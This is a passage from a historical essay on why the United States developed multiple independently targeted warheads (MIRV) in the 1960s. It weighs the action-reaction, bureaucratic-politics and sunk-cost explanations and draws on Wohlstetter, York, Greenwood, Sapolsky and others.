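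Wohlstetter's distinction is a little too sharp, because separate aiming also helps against a defence. Buchonnet notes that a MIRVed missile can send its warheads to the same target along quite different paths, and Harvey Sapolsky writes in his history of the Polaris programme that the spacing of the warheads, as well as their number, helps them get through. An interceptor with a nuclear warhead may destroy several warheads that fly close together. So a wish to beat Soviet defences explains multiple warheads very well but separate aiming only in part.

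The Pentagon's weapons programmes are better evidence of its motives than its officials' later statements. From 1962 it deployed three versions of Minuteman's Mark 11 re-entry vehicle that it had hardened against nuclear explosions in flight, and it added chaff to the last. It asked for decoys or other penetration aids with every version of the Mark 12. In November 1963 it authorised the Navy to start defining a successor to Polaris that would be better at reaching defended cities, months before a contractor proposed MIRV for it. All this shows that the Pentagon was seriously worried about Soviet defences. Buchonnet's judgement that either motive would probably have been enough fits these decisions better than Laird's flat denial.

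### A defence built, expected or feared

Much of the disagreement is over what "reaction" means. A government can react to a weapon the other side has deployed, to good evidence that the other side is developing one, or to its own estimate of the worst the other side might do.

Soviet deployment came too late to explain why the Pentagon chose MIRV. The Pentagon had approved MIRVs for both services by the autumn of 1964, and York dated the American reaction to 1965. Soviet deployment could have influenced later decisions, such as the 1966 decision to pay for Minuteman III, and York was talking about the decision to deploy MIRVs.

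The dates fit a response to an expected Soviet missile defence much better. Buchonnet writes that Americans assumed in the late 1950s that the Soviets were working on one, and confirmed it in 1960. In October 1961, the Soviets carried out nuclear tests connected with missile defence, and a Soviet official announced that an interceptor had hit a re-entry vehicle. Laird's point about the budget does not rule out a reaction to this evidence. Acting early was not foolish, because six years passed between the choice of MIRV and the first Minuteman III in its silo. If the Pentagon had waited for Soviet interceptors to appear, it might have spent years without a way to counter them.

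But the Pentagon went well beyond the evidence. In August 1961 its research office produced a "Missile Penetration Study", which forecast disastrous losses of American warheads if the Soviets upgraded two anti-aircraft missiles, the SA-2 and the SA-4. The study assumed that these might become as good at stopping single warheads as the American Nike Zeus system was supposed to be. Nobody had seen a Soviet missile perform that well, so the forecast was based partly on what Americans expected of their own system.

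McNamara thought in a similar way about numbers. In December 1962 he told President Kennedy that he would take the estimated requirement for strategic forces, "double it and buy it". A few years later the Pentagon sped up Poseidon as a hedge against a greater Soviet threat than it expected, including a full-scale ABM system and MIRVs on the big Soviet missiles. So American planners hurried a MIRVed missile partly because they feared Soviet MIRVs, which did not appear until the mid-1970s. In 1968 a Senate subcommittee whose most influential member was Henry Jackson made this kind of reasoning explicit. It reported that if MIRVs were within American ability, prudence required the United States to assume that they were within Soviet ability too. By this reasoning, each American technical success implied a new Soviet threat.

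If the United States was responding to the interceptors around Moscow, the Soviets could have prevented American MIRVs by leaving the city undefended. But if it was responding to forecasts based on Nike Zeus, that would not have reassured the Americans for long. The Soviets stopped at about 70 interceptors, and Foster was still telling Congress about the cities they might defend next.

The rival explanation, that the Pentagon had too many targets, is also partly about Soviet weapons. The target list grew because the Soviet Union built more military sites and protected some of them better, and because American intelligence found more of them. But the list also depended on what Americans chose to attack. In the early 1960s the United States had about ten times as many long-range missiles and bombers as the Soviet Union. A thousand Minutemen would easily have covered the 70 or so Soviet launch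 pads that American intelligence knew of in 1963. The Soviets had concentrated on medium-range missiles and bombers that could reach American bases overseas, which added targets. Even so, the list outgrew the force mainly because the United States adopted a war plan that called for destroying Soviet military power in general, which Soviet weapons did not oblige it to do.

### Wohlstetter against the spiral

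In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), Wohlstetter widened his argument from MIRV to the whole idea of an arms race. He accepted that each side's forces had some effect on the other's, but objected to the further claim that American planners always overestimate the Soviet threat, build too much to meet it, and so force Moscow to do the same, with spending and danger growing at each step.

Wohlstetter (1974), in *Rivals, But No "Race"*, tested the claim that the United States overestimated Soviet deployments. He took all 51 long-term forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber deployments from the annual reports of the Secretary of Defense between 1962 and 1972, and compared them with what the Soviets actually deployed. The first, made in February 1962, was for between 350 and 650 ICBM launchers by mid-1967. He found that the Soviets passed the middle of the forecast range in 49 of the 51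 cases and the top of the range in 42. On average they added at least twice as many missiles as expected. In the "missile gap" of about 1960, Americans expected far more Soviet ICBMs than appeared, but they also underestimated Soviet medium-range launchers by roughly as much.

Wohlstetter also objected to the logic of the action-reaction argument. American planners who overestimate a threat may build more, but they may also decide that the contest is hopeless and build nothing. McNamara himself had rejected a thick ABM system because the Soviets could always add enough missiles to defeat it. Underestimating a threat can also lead to more building. In the 1950s the United States spent heavily on air defence partly because its analysts underrated hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles, which made the job look easier than it was. If "reaction" covers building more, building less and doing nothing,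 Wohlstetter wrote, then the action-reaction phenomenon is only "a portentous tautology".

This is a serious problem for McNamara's claim that actions "necessarily" trigger reactions. It does less damage to the narrower claim about MIRV, because planners can underestimate some weapons and overestimate others. The forecasts Wohlstetter studied were of missiles and bombers, while the American MIRV was a hedge against interceptors. The Pentagon feared far more interceptors than the Soviets built, and it also expected Soviet MIRVs too early.

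Wohlstetter also argued that there was no race to explain, because American strategic forces were shrinking. In 1974 dollars, annual spending on them fell from over $19 billion in the peak years around 1960 to $6.77 billion in 1974. The total explosive power of the stockpile had peaked at two and a half times its 1972 level. Because large explosions waste some of their power, he also used "equivalent megatonnage", which raises each warhead's yield in megatons to the power 2/3 before adding up the results. This had fallen by nearly half since 1960.

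But equivalent megatonnage barely reflects what MIRVs added. It measures the area that explosions would destroy, while critics of MIRV worried about how many separate targets a missile could hit and how accurately. A Minuteman I with one 1.2-megaton warhead scores about 1.13. A Minuteman III with three 170-kiloton warheads scores about 0.92, although it can destroy three widely separated targets and the older missile only one. Wohlstetter also counted warheads and found about 50 percent more on offensive weapons in 1972 than around 1960, but his figures end when the United States had only begun to deploy MIRVs.

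Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official under President Johnson, published the best-known reply, "Apes on a Treadmill", in 1975. *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019), by his grandson, also called Paul Warnke, says that the elder Warnke did not dispute the figures but rejected the premise that an advantage in nuclear weapons was worth having. He repeated York's account that the United States had answered Soviet ABM work in the mid-1960s with multiple warheads and an ABM system of its own, and said that Moscow was now imitating it. He proposed that Washington suspend many of its new programmes and show further restraint only if Moscow responded in kind.

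An article in The New York Review of Books disputed Wohlstetter's history. It argued that over twenty years the Soviet threat had seldom turned out worse than the intelligence agencies' worst case, and that pessimistic officials kept treating the worst case as the likely one. Wohlstetter's case is stronger on launcher numbers between 1962 and 1972. He chose the Secretary's forecasts partly because the top of their range was higher than the highest intelligence estimate, and the Soviets usually exceeded even that. The article's criticism is much more accurate for missile defence. The dispute has continued since the Cold War. A study by the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) updates Wohlstetter's case and says that critics use the action-reaction story to blame American programmes for arms races.

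### The Soviet MIRVs

The last part of York's spiral, in which Soviet MIRVs lead to an American ABM system, doesn't fit the dates well. A table of Soviet missiles in *The Origin of MIRV* dates the first flight of an SS-9 with three warheads to 1968. McNamara had announced the year before that the United States would build an ABM system, giving China as the reason. The Nixon administration then used the SS-9 to justify changing the system's main purpose to protecting Minuteman.

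As far as York could tell, the SS-9 did not carry MIRVs either, although American officials disputed this later when a ban was under discussion. The SS-9 version with three warheads entered service in 1971, and a smaller missile, the SS-11, followed with three in 1973. Both seem to have been MRVs. The same table gives 1975 as the year MIRVs entered service on two new missiles, the SS-17 with four warheads and the SS-19 with six, compared with three on Minuteman III. A version of the very large SS-18 followed in 1976 with eight to ten.

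The Soviets could have copied the Americans, judging by the order of events. McNamara described MIRV in a Life magazine interview in September 1967, the United States began flight tests in August 1968, and the new Soviet missiles first flew in 1972 and 1973. Soviet design bureaux had started work on those missiles in the mid-1960s, before the interview, but they may have added MIRVs to the plans later. York, who had no inside knowledge of Soviet decisions, said only that American work had "probably" stimulated theirs.

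If the Soviets were copying, they did not need MIRVs for the reason Americans usually gave in public, which was to get through missile defences. York had suggested that Soviet engineers probably justified their programme as American engineers had justified theirs. By the time the first Soviet MIRVs entered service, the 1972 treaty had limited missile defences on both sides. Buchonnet began his 1976 history by asking why the Soviets were paying for MIRVs when neither the United States nor China had extensive defences. He left the question open, but took the deployment as proof that the Soviets thought MIRVs worth having.

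Each warhead on the Soviet SS-17 and SS-19 had more than three times the yield of a Minuteman III warhead, and Soviet engineers quickly fitted more accurate versions, which they must have begun developing well before the first MIRVs were ready. This suggests that the Soviets wanted to destroy American missiles in their silos, as *The Origin of MIRV* concludes. They could have wanted this because the United States threatened Soviet silos or because they independently wanted to limit the damage from an American attack, and the missiles would look much the same in either case.

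Soviet silos provide better evidence of a reaction. Between 1970 and 1974, the Soviets built silos to withstand a blast pressure of 300 psi, three times as much as many older ones. By one estimate, silos for the new MIRVed missiles could eventually withstand about 2,500 psi. Stronger silos would be a sensible response to more numerous and accurate American warheads, although a cautious planner might have built them anyway. They also reduced any ability the United States may have had in the 1960s to destroy Soviet missiles.

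Harold Brown, who became Secretary of Defense in 1977, is supposed to have said that the Soviets built up when the United States built up, and also when it slowed down. Arms Control Wonk calls this a sadder and wiser view than McNamara's. Soviet MIRVs are consistent with the first half of the remark, but they are not evidence for or against the second, because the United States had already been deploying MIRVs for two years when the Soviet missiles that would carry them first flew.

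## What did the Air Force, the Navy and the Secretary of Defense each want?

The Pentagon had two military reasons for MIRV. It had more targets than missiles, and Soviet missile defences might grow. Offices differed in which reason they cared about, and some wanted or resisted MIRV for reasons that had little to do with the Soviet Union. The bureaucratic explanation starts from these differences and treats a government decision as the outcome of bargaining between offices, so the result may match nobody's plan.

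Graham Allison, a political scientist whose book on the Cuban missile crisis had popularised this approach, applied it to weapons with Frederic Morris in *Armaments and Arms Control* (1975). They argued that a country's weapons depend heavily on the services and laboratories that develop them, on the habits and goals of those organisations, and on bargaining among officials who each see only part of the problem. This contradicted the usual assumption that a government works out what threats it faces and then picks weapons to meet them.

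Most of the evidence on MIRV comes from Greenwood's *Making the MIRV* and Harvey Sapolsky's *The Polaris System Development* (1972), a history of the Navy office that built the submarine missiles. Gray's *Learning from History* (1979) reviewed both and noted as a weakness of the first that Greenwood kept the full record of his interviews in his own files and offered only to consider inquiries from "serious scholars". Much of the inside story therefore rests on what officials told one researcher when MIRV was already controversial.

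### The Air Force and the small warhead

The Air Force may not have pressed for MIRVs, even though it got the first ones. It had a history of neglecting weapons that didn't fit its idea of itself. It was slow to develop the first American ICBM, as described in Edmund Beard's history, which Gray's review also covers. Its early missile work gave priority to missiles that its aircraft could carry.

Greenwood found that parts of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and the land-based missiles, disliked MIRV, although it was no threat to pilots. Officers there wanted large warheads and distrusted complicated devices. Similarly, according to *The Origin of MIRV*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, strongly preferred one bigger warhead on each missile.

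This preference was reasonable. Assuming a CEP of a quarter of a mile, Hafemeister's formula gives the 1.2-megaton warhead that Minuteman already carried an 84 per cent chance of destroying a 300 psi silo. One 200-kiloton warhead would have a 43 per cent chance, and three aimed at the same silo would have an 81 per cent chance. For an officer whose job was to destroy a particular silo, MIRV therefore offered roughly the same result through a new and untried mechanism.

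An analyst looking at the whole force would instead count the total number of silos destroyed. If the three small warheads go to three different silos, they destroy about 1.3 on average, compared with 0.84 for the big one. The advantage is larger against weaker targets. Against silos that can withstand only 100 psi, like many Soviet silos of the 1960s, the averages are about 2.1 and 0.98. Much of the argument over warhead size was about whether to measure the odds of destroying each target or the total number of targets destroyed.

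According to Greenwood, the Air Force staff in Washington also worried that MIRV would weaken the service's case for more Minutemen. Its best argument for them was that it had more targets than missiles. MIRV would solve that problem without new silos, which is why McNamara liked it.

The civilians won the Air Force's support partly by pressing for it and partly by funding something else the service wanted. Greenwood describes the Mark 17, a large warhead, as part of this bargain. Officers who thought the Mark 12 too small could accept it more easily if a bigger warhead was also coming. When the Pentagon later cancelled the Mark 17, Minuteman III was seven months from its first test flight, and the missile went ahead anyway. The concession had helped get the programme through its early years, when Air Force opposition could have hurt it most.

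The Air Force was also divided. The contractors and officers who developed its missiles were much keener on MIRV than the people who would operate them, and an Air Force contractor took the idea to the Navy. According to Greenwood, when the service did argue for MIRV, it stressed that separately aimed warheads could make precise strikes on military targets in or near cities, or symbolic attacks on dams and nuclear plants. These arguments came from people who wanted missiles for fighting a nuclear war as well as deterring one, and they were quite different from the Navy's.

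### An instruction to the Navy

The Navy set up its Special Projects Office in 1955 to build Polaris. Sapolsky attributed the office's success in an unfriendly bureaucracy to four strategies. Its leaders presented Polaris as unlike anything else the country had, brought potential critics into the programme, gave up some short-term gains to keep long-term support, and advertised new management techniques that made the office look efficient.

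The first of these mattered most for MIRV. The Navy sold Polaris as a weapon that would survive an attack and then destroy cities. This kept it out of direct competition with the Air Force, whose bombers and missiles were supposed to destroy Soviet forces. The Navy had reason to avoid that competition. In 1959 the Air Force wanted Strategic Air Command to take control of the Navy's Polaris submarines. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, a memoir of his career as an Air Force analyst, Kent recalls that a general put him in charge of the dispute before the Joint Chiefs and told him the Air Force had to win.

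The Navy kept its submarines, but by the early 1960s its Special Projects office was running short of work. McNamara's office would not pay for the larger missile it had proposed, the Polaris B-3, and in the spring of 1963 Special Projects began moving staff from missiles to deep-sea rescue. Its missile work revived that November, when the Pentagon let it start on the successor to Polaris. Special Projects had good technical reasons for giving that missile many warheads. It had a three-warhead MRV almost ready for service, and it had learned from tests that convincing decoys were hard to make. Robert Wertheim, who later ran the office, observed that the best decoy weighs as much as a warhead and looks just like one, so it might as well be a warhead.

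Small warheads also suited attacks on cities. Ten 50-kiloton warheads can destroy an area about 30 per cent larger than the three 200-kiloton warheads of the last Polaris missile can, although their combined yield is lower. Attacking cities did not require accuracy good enough to hit a silo.

In November 1964 the Pentagon told Special Projects to include MIRV and advanced guidance in the B-3 design. *The Origin of MIRV* quotes Sapolsky, who writes that this directive gave the next Navy missile the potential to attack hard targets as well as cities, a new mission. Officials called the change an insurance measure. Sapolsky writes that they did not discuss at any length with the office's staff what the insurance would provide, and that only a few people in the programme fully understood that its purpose might have changed. He says the Pentagon added the capability in "quasi-secrecy". In January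 1965 President Johnson announced the missile under a new name, Poseidon, and mentioned its greater flexibility in choosing targets.

Official claims about Poseidon show that the Pentagon had attacks on hard targets in mind. Officials said the missile would have twice the payload and twice the accuracy of the last Polaris, making it eight times as effective against such targets. Doubling the accuracy multiplies lethality by four, and doubling the number of warheads accounts for the remaining factor of two. Most of the improvement therefore came from accuracy, which adds almost nothing to an attack on a city.

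The Navy was divided over this mission, so civilians did not simply force it on the service. In November 1962 the Chief of Naval Operations showed interest in a submarine missile for hard targets, though the Navy then dropped the idea. Arleigh Burke, who led the Navy when Polaris began, said that the size of the Polaris fleet was calculated entirely from military targets, many of them near cities. In the mid-1960s a group of naval officers who called themselves the Great Circle Group argued that the Navy would lose importance if only the Air Force could destroy hard targets. The strongest resistance was in Special Projects, whose technical director, Levering Smith, had a reputation as an opponent of counterforce.

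Special Projects quickly built the MIRV, the half of the directive that fitted the missile it already wanted. Work on the other half, better guidance, went much more slowly. In early 1966 engineers first evaluated a system that would correct a missile's course by sighting on stars. They began advanced development in 1968 and dropped the system in 1970, by which time Congress had also become unwilling to pay for more accurate Poseidons. Smith's views may partly explain the slow progress, but star-sighting guidance was also a difficult technology.

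### McNamara's two uses

McNamara wanted MIRV, and *The Origin of MIRV* attributes this to two demands from the Joint Chiefs that he was resisting. They wanted an ABM system, but MIRV showed that an attacker could always overwhelm one. They also wanted many more ICBM launchers, but MIRV let him cover more targets with the same number.

The first reason was cost. Harold Brown, then the Pentagon's research chief, ordered a study comparing what one side would spend to limit damage with what the other would spend to cause it. Kent, who worked on the study, recalls that it found causing damage cheaper. If the United States could add warheads more cheaply than the Soviet Union could add interceptors, Soviet warheads would presumably be cheaper to add than American interceptors too, and a large American ABM system would be a waste of money.

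This argument required only that MIRVs be shown to work, since it concerned what the Soviets could do to an American defence. The case for deploying them rested on the second reason, holding down the number of launchers. In late 1966 McNamara proposed to Johnson that the United States keep 1,000 Minutemen, fit 400 of them with MIRVs by mid-1972, and build Poseidon for 31 submarines. With three warheads on each Minuteman III, the land-based force would carry 1,800 warheads. Without MIRVs, the Air Force would have needed 800 more silos to match that.

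Submarines would carry far more of the new warheads. Thirty-one submarines, each with 16 missiles carrying ten warheads apiece, would hold almost 5,000 separately aimed warheads. Most of the new warheads would therefore go to the Navy, which had promoted its missiles as a deterrent for use against cities. Most of the staff building the Navy's missiles did not fully understand that the mission might have changed.

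McNamara warned in public that each side's weapons provoke the other's, yet he approved the weapon that increased American warheads the most. His policy makes more sense if one thinks of him as trying to control a budget. Congress, the services and the press counted missiles, so a limit of 1,000 Minutemen looked like restraint. Warheads were less visible, and the government hardly spoke of MIRV in public before McNamara's Life interview in 1967.

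McNamara's office also gave the strategic forces two jobs, and MIRV helped with both. One was assured destruction, for which warheads had to get past defences. The other was damage limitation, which meant reducing the harm from a Soviet attack through measures such as bomb shelters, missile defence or destroying Soviet missiles before launch. McNamara gave more and more weight to assured destruction during the 1960s. This shift should have weakened the programme if he had approved MIRV only for damage limitation, but its supporters could put more weight on getting past defences instead.

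### Who persuaded whom?

In 1983 Garwin told a version of the common story about the arms race, in which generals demand weapons and civilians give in. In his account, the Secretary of Defense wanted MIRV as a hedge against a Soviet ABM system, because extra warheads were certain to work and decoys might not, while the military wanted it simply because more warheads destroy more targets.

*The Origin of MIRV* calls this "something of a gloss" for the earliest stages, when the Joint Chiefs wanted one large warhead and civilian officials such as Brown reportedly "educated" them about the advantages of several. The evidence from each service fits this account. Brown's research office had turned the Mark 12 towards multiple warheads in December 1962, and the order to MIRV the Navy's missile came from above. So the common story is closer to backwards for the decision to start development. It fits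 later years better, when the services had programmes, budgets and crews in training.

The civilians came from the weapons business themselves, though. York, Brown and Foster held the top research post in the Pentagon one after another from 1958 to 1973, and each had previously directed Livermore. Brown, who had reportedly persuaded the Joint Chiefs, became Secretary of the Air Force in October 1965 and was running the service when the Pentagon authorised Minuteman III the following March. These backgrounds give York's technological explanation some support, because a research chief who knew from his own laboratory that small warheads were feasible was likely to see the value of MIRV sooner than an officer who had spent his career in bombers.

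Kent also describes competition within the Secretary's office, between the research office and Systems Analysis, the group of economists and analysts McNamara used to compare the cost of weapons. MIRV offered the research office an advanced technology and Systems Analysis more targets covered for each dollar, so it avoided the disputes between them that many other weapons faced.

By late 1966 there was little left to argue about over MIRV. On 6 December McNamara and the Joint Chiefs met Johnson at Austin to settle the defence budget. The *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas* (1966) list the five major issues on which they still disagreed: an ABM system, a new bomber, a new ICBM, the structure of the Army and the number of nuclear-powered escort ships. MIRV is not on the list, although McNamara's plans put it on both Minuteman and Poseidon. The chiefs were plainly willing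 to take their disagreements to the president, and they did not raise this one. That doesn't prove they had always liked MIRV, since the main decision had been made two years earlier.

### Did rivalry between the services drive it?

In 1964 the Air Force and the Navy were cooperating, at least on the warhead. If competition between them had driven the programme, they should have been racing each other to get MIRVs. The Pentagon authorised development of the Mark 12 that year for both Minuteman and Polaris. Minutes of a September 1964 meeting at the Navy's Special Projects Office, *SPO STG FBM 45th Mtg Excerpts*, record plans to fly Mark 12s on six old Polaris missiles to test their fuzes. An official reported that the missiles would fall 100 to 150 miles short of the 1,423 miles they needed to fly. The office did not yet have the money for the tests. For a related proposal, it expected the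 Pentagon's research agencies to pay while the Navy managed the tests.

The rivalry had more effect on the design. Poseidon got its own smaller warhead instead of the Mark 12. This suited a Navy office that wanted many warheads to saturate a city's defences. The Air Force kept the larger Mark 12, which had a better chance of destroying a silo once accuracy improved. Rivalry may also have made cancellation harder later, because a service that gave up its MIRVs while the other kept them would have lost part of its role. That seems likely, but Sapolsky's and Greenwood's evidence is mostly about how the programmes began.

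The sharper contest was between the Air Force and the Secretary's office, over the new ICBM on the Austin list. The Air Force wanted a very large missile, the WS-120A, to carry many accurate MIRVs against hard targets. In November 1966 civilian officials insisted on first comparing possible future missiles, in a study called Strat-X. Lloyd Wilson, an engineer who had worked on the multiple warheads for Polaris, defined the criteria. Candidates had to survive an attack and get through to Soviet cities and industry, but the ability to destroy silos was optional. A proposed long-range submarine missile, which later became Trident, ranked first, and the WS-120A was dropped. Graham Spinardi, whose *From Polaris to Trident* (1994) covers the whole Navy programme, thinks the study was probably meant to kill the Air Force missile.

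The Secretary's office stopped the WS-120A even though the Air Force was pressing for it, but let Minuteman III go ahead. Both were Air Force missiles with separately aimed warheads. The WS-120A would have been a big new missile designed for an openly counterforce role, while Minuteman III was McNamara's way of avoiding new missiles. Since the Secretary's office could stop a MIRVed missile it disliked, it is hard to blame MIRV on officials losing control of the services.

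### Agreement without a purpose

The bureaucratic explanation can be too easy, because almost every large weapon has supporters in several offices, and an investigator who interviews enough of them will find a variety of motives. Everyone might have accepted MIRV simply because it was a cheap way to aim at more targets. The bureaucratic explanation is useful only if it explains something that MIRV's low cost doesn't.

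Bureaucratic interests help explain why MIRV met less resistance than weapons that hurt a powerful office. Garwin said that he had pushed since the mid-1960s for a cruise missile that bombers could launch from a distance, and that the Air Force kept cancelling it because it threatened the B-1, a new bomber meant to fly into Soviet airspace. Such a missile could also have been a cheap way to strike more targets. The dispute over new bombers, between the Secretary's office on one side and the Air Force and its allies in Congress on the other, lasted about sixteen years. MIRV had early opponents in the Air Force, but they stood to lose only an argument for more missiles, and they had the Mark 17 as compensation.

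It also explains why there was so little discussion of the purpose of a weapon that raised the number of American warheads so much. McNamara could hold down launchers and argue against ABM, Special Projects got the new missile it had failed to get as the B-3, and the Air Force got a better Minuteman. None of them had to persuade the others to accept its reasons, and trying might have caused trouble. If the Pentagon had called Poseidon a silo-destroyer from the start, Levering Smith and others who saw it as a deterrent would have had a reason to object. The Air Force, in turn, could have asked why Minuteman III needed separately aimed warheads if the Pentagon had described it purely as a way to beat interceptors.

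MIRV only partly fits Allison and Morris's general claim. They were right that nobody designed it to answer one agreed threat. But their emphasis on services and laboratories suggests that senior officials would arrive late and choose among programmes already under way. With MIRV, those officials intervened early, redirected a warhead already in development and gave the Navy a mission its own missile office had not asked for. Greenwood gives senior officials more weight, explaining the programme by a mixture of technical opportunity, bureaucratic interests, those officials' strategic preferences and uncertainty about Soviet plans. His explanation is more complicated than any one of the rival theories and fits the record better, but it makes it hard to tell which factors were necessary.

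An office that wanted to stop MIRV later would have had to deal with all these reasons at once. Potter found that the critics' main charge, that MIRVs threatened the other side's missiles, hardly changed after 1965 and that supporters seldom tried to refute it. They did not need to, because when one of their own reasons weakened, they could still use the others.

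## Did contracts and money already spent keep the programme going?

By 1969 the Pentagon had been paying for MIRV for about five years, and several large firms were building it. This gave the programme some support that did not depend on what people thought it was for. Saying that such a programme has become too expensive to stop may mean three different things.

People who say that contracts and money already spent kept a weapons programme going may mean any of three things. Officials may commit the sunk-cost fallacy, continuing because stopping would "waste" money that is already gone. A half-built weapon may be cheap to finish, which is a good reason to finish it. Or the firms and project offices doing the work may want it to continue and have enough influence to get their way.

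### A weapon that costs 10 and is worth 6

Suppose a weapon costs 10 units of money to build and is worth 6 to the country. Nobody should start building it, because it would lose 4. But if the government starts anyway and spends 5, finishing costs another 5 and produces something worth 6, a gain of 1. The whole programme still loses 4, but stopping would lose 5, so even an official who opposed it from the beginning should now vote to finish.

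| Already spent | Cost to finish | Gain from finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −4 |
| 2 | 8 | −2 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | +1 |
| 8 | 2 | +4 |

Once the government has spent 4, finishing the programme is worth the remaining cost. A supporter who can get that much approved, perhaps as research that commits nobody to anything, never has to justify the full cost of 10. Early decisions therefore matter most, even though they look small at the time.

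The sunk-cost fallacy is different. Suppose that after spending 5, the government learns that the weapon is worth only 3 and would cost another 5 to finish. It should stop. An official who insists on finishing so that the first 5 isn't wasted commits the fallacy and loses another 2.

The cost of finishing a weapon also matters only if the weapon is worth having. Critics of MIRV thought it would make the United States less safe. If they were right, the government should not have finished it even if finishing cost nothing. Showing that most of the money had already been spent would not have answered their objection.

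Officials also had only a rough idea of the costs. In *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969), a subcommittee of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs reported estimates of $10 billion to $20 billion for fitting MIRV to American missiles as planned. Weapons costs in general were hard to track. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, could get enough detail to compare cost estimates over time for only 38 of 57 weapon systems, according to its *Status of the Acquisition of Selected Major Weapon Systems* (1970).

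### What the Pentagon had bought when SALT opened

The Air Force gave out the main work on Minuteman III early. *Space and Missile Systems Organization* (1979), the Air Force historian John T. Greenwood's chronology of the office that managed the missiles, records that in August 1965 the Air Force told Autonetics, a division of North American Aviation, to develop the post-boost system. McNamara approved Minuteman III that December. In April 1966 the Air Force added the new missile to Boeing's existing Minuteman contract by a change notice. General Electric's Mark 12 had made its first test flight on a Minuteman II three weeks earlier. The rocket-motor maker Thiokol fired a trial version of the bigger third stage in January 1967.

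For Poseidon there is a budget. In late 1966 McNamara proposed to spend $3.2 billion over the five fiscal years from July 1967 to finish developing the missile and deploy it. Only $700 million of this was for the first year. So if spending followed the plan, more than three-quarters of the five-year total still lay ahead when Poseidon first flew in August 1968. (The figure leaves out what the Navy had spent before July 1967.)

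When SALT opened in November 1969, the Pentagon had done most of the development and very little of the production. The Air Force began converting silos at Minot, North Dakota, in January 1970 and finished its first Minuteman III meant for a silo on 3 March. It completed the first 150 missiles in December 1971 and the last of the 550 in July 1975. Poseidon, which the Pentagon had hoped to have ready by the summer of 1970, entered service in 1971.

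This weakens the case that MIRV was too nearly finished to stop. The Pentagon could also have halted production after 150 or 300 missiles and kept using those it had. A halt would not have left silos empty, because Minuteman III was replacing older missiles that still worked. But the development money had paid for the ability to build the rest at a known cost, which made each further missile look like better value than the whole programme had looked in 1964.

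The Air Force's practice of "concurrency" also pushed spending forward. Since the 1950s its missile office had developed, tested and produced missiles at the same time to save years. It launched the last of 25 test missiles in the basic Minuteman III programme on 28 July 1970, more than five weeks after handing the first ten missiles to the crews at Minot. In the terms of the example, concurrency can take a programme past the point where finishing is worth the remaining cost, before anyone has learned what the weapon is worth.

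### Weapons the Pentagon wrote off

The Pentagon was willing to cancel programmes on which it had already spent money. It dropped the Mark 17 warhead after spending $45 million on it. In June 1969 it cancelled the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, a military space station that President Johnson had approved in 1965 at a planned cost of $1.5 billion. Officials cited the need to cut defence spending and progress with unmanned satellites. In August 1970 it ended the Hard Rock Silo programme, a two-year effort to build much stronger silos for Minuteman III.

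The Air Force even scrapped missiles that it had finished and paid for. At the end of 1962 it had 132 launchers for Atlas and 54 for Titan I, its first two ICBMs. It retired the last of them in June 1965. Greenwood's chronology describes them as less efficient and less economical than Minuteman, and the money already spent on them apparently did not keep them in service.

Still, the people who ran Atlas and Titan I lost little, because their organisation was getting a thousand Minutemen in exchange. Giving up MIRV would have been a greater loss, because no newer weapon was waiting to replace it and the Air Force had already cancelled the Mark 17, the new single warhead that Minuteman III could have carried instead. These cases are therefore strong evidence against the sunk-cost explanation but very little evidence against the idea that organisations protect their work.

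### Boeing, Lockheed and the next order

The political scientist James Kurth made the best-known argument about contractors in "Why We Buy the Weapons We Do" (1973). He observed that when a large aerospace firm came to the end of one big order, the government tended to give it another, usually for a similar weapon. He called this the follow-on imperative. A production line depends on trained people as well as machines, so if it closes, the government may not be able to restart it when needed. Even if nobody bribes or bullies them, officials therefore have a reason to keep the line busy.

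Boeing fits the pattern well. The Air Force added Minuteman III to Boeing's contract in April 1966, a year before the last of the thousand Minuteman launchers went to Strategic Air Command. The Air Force was also replacing Minuteman I with Minuteman II at two older bases. That work lasted until June 1969, and the conversion to Minuteman III began the following January, so the firm had almost no gap between jobs. Assembly of Minuteman III went on until November 1978, more than three years after the last silo had received its missile. Some of the late missiles were presumably for test flights, but the continued production is also what one would expect if someone wanted to keep the line open.

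Lockheed, which built the Navy's submarine missiles, fits at least as well. It went from Polaris to Poseidon in the 1960s. In September 1971, the year Poseidon entered service, the Pentagon approved work on a longer-range submarine missile, which became Trident. Advanced development began that December.

Both sequences have other possible explanations, though. Minuteman III was a modified Minuteman II, and the Air Force would have needed a strong reason to give the modification to a firm that had never built a Minuteman. Lockheed's interest is hard to separate from that of its customer, the Navy's Special Projects Office, which had also been short of missile work before Poseidon. A new missile suited both, and the dates do not show which pushed harder for it.

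Patterns like Kurth's can also arise by chance. Six days after the Pentagon cancelled the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, which Douglas Aircraft was to build, the Air Force gave McDonnell Douglas, the merged firm, a contract to study a reusable spacecraft. Three rival firms received similar contracts on the same day, and the Air Force had picked all four for early design work the month before, so the contract was probably not compensation for the cancellation.

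Even if Kurth was right about both firms, his argument explains new missiles better than it explains MIRV. A Minuteman III with one large warhead would have kept Boeing just as busy, and a Poseidon that scattered its warheads around a single city would have done the same for Lockheed. The firms that gained specifically from MIRV made its parts, such as the post-boost system and the re-entry vehicle. One of them may have been the contractor that took the idea to the Navy. But the Mark 12 had gone out to bid before the Pentagon chose MIRV, so the need to fill an idle MIRV factory was not why General Electric got that job.

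Contractors did not always win, either. Defense Secretary Laird asked in April 1969 for money to make Poseidon significantly more accurate, then withdrew the request under pressure from the Senate. He asked again the next year, and *The Origin of MIRV* reports that Congress struck the money out. Congress was paying for the missile itself at the same time. *The Many Lines of Defense*, a journal article on how the United States buys weapons, argues that decisions come out of a changing balance among the firms that build weapons, the services that use them and the legislators who pay. It rejects the popular picture of a single, unified military-industrial complex. That view helps explain how legislators could please the Navy and its contractors by funding Poseidon and still refuse an improvement that many of them thought provocative.

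### Technological momentum

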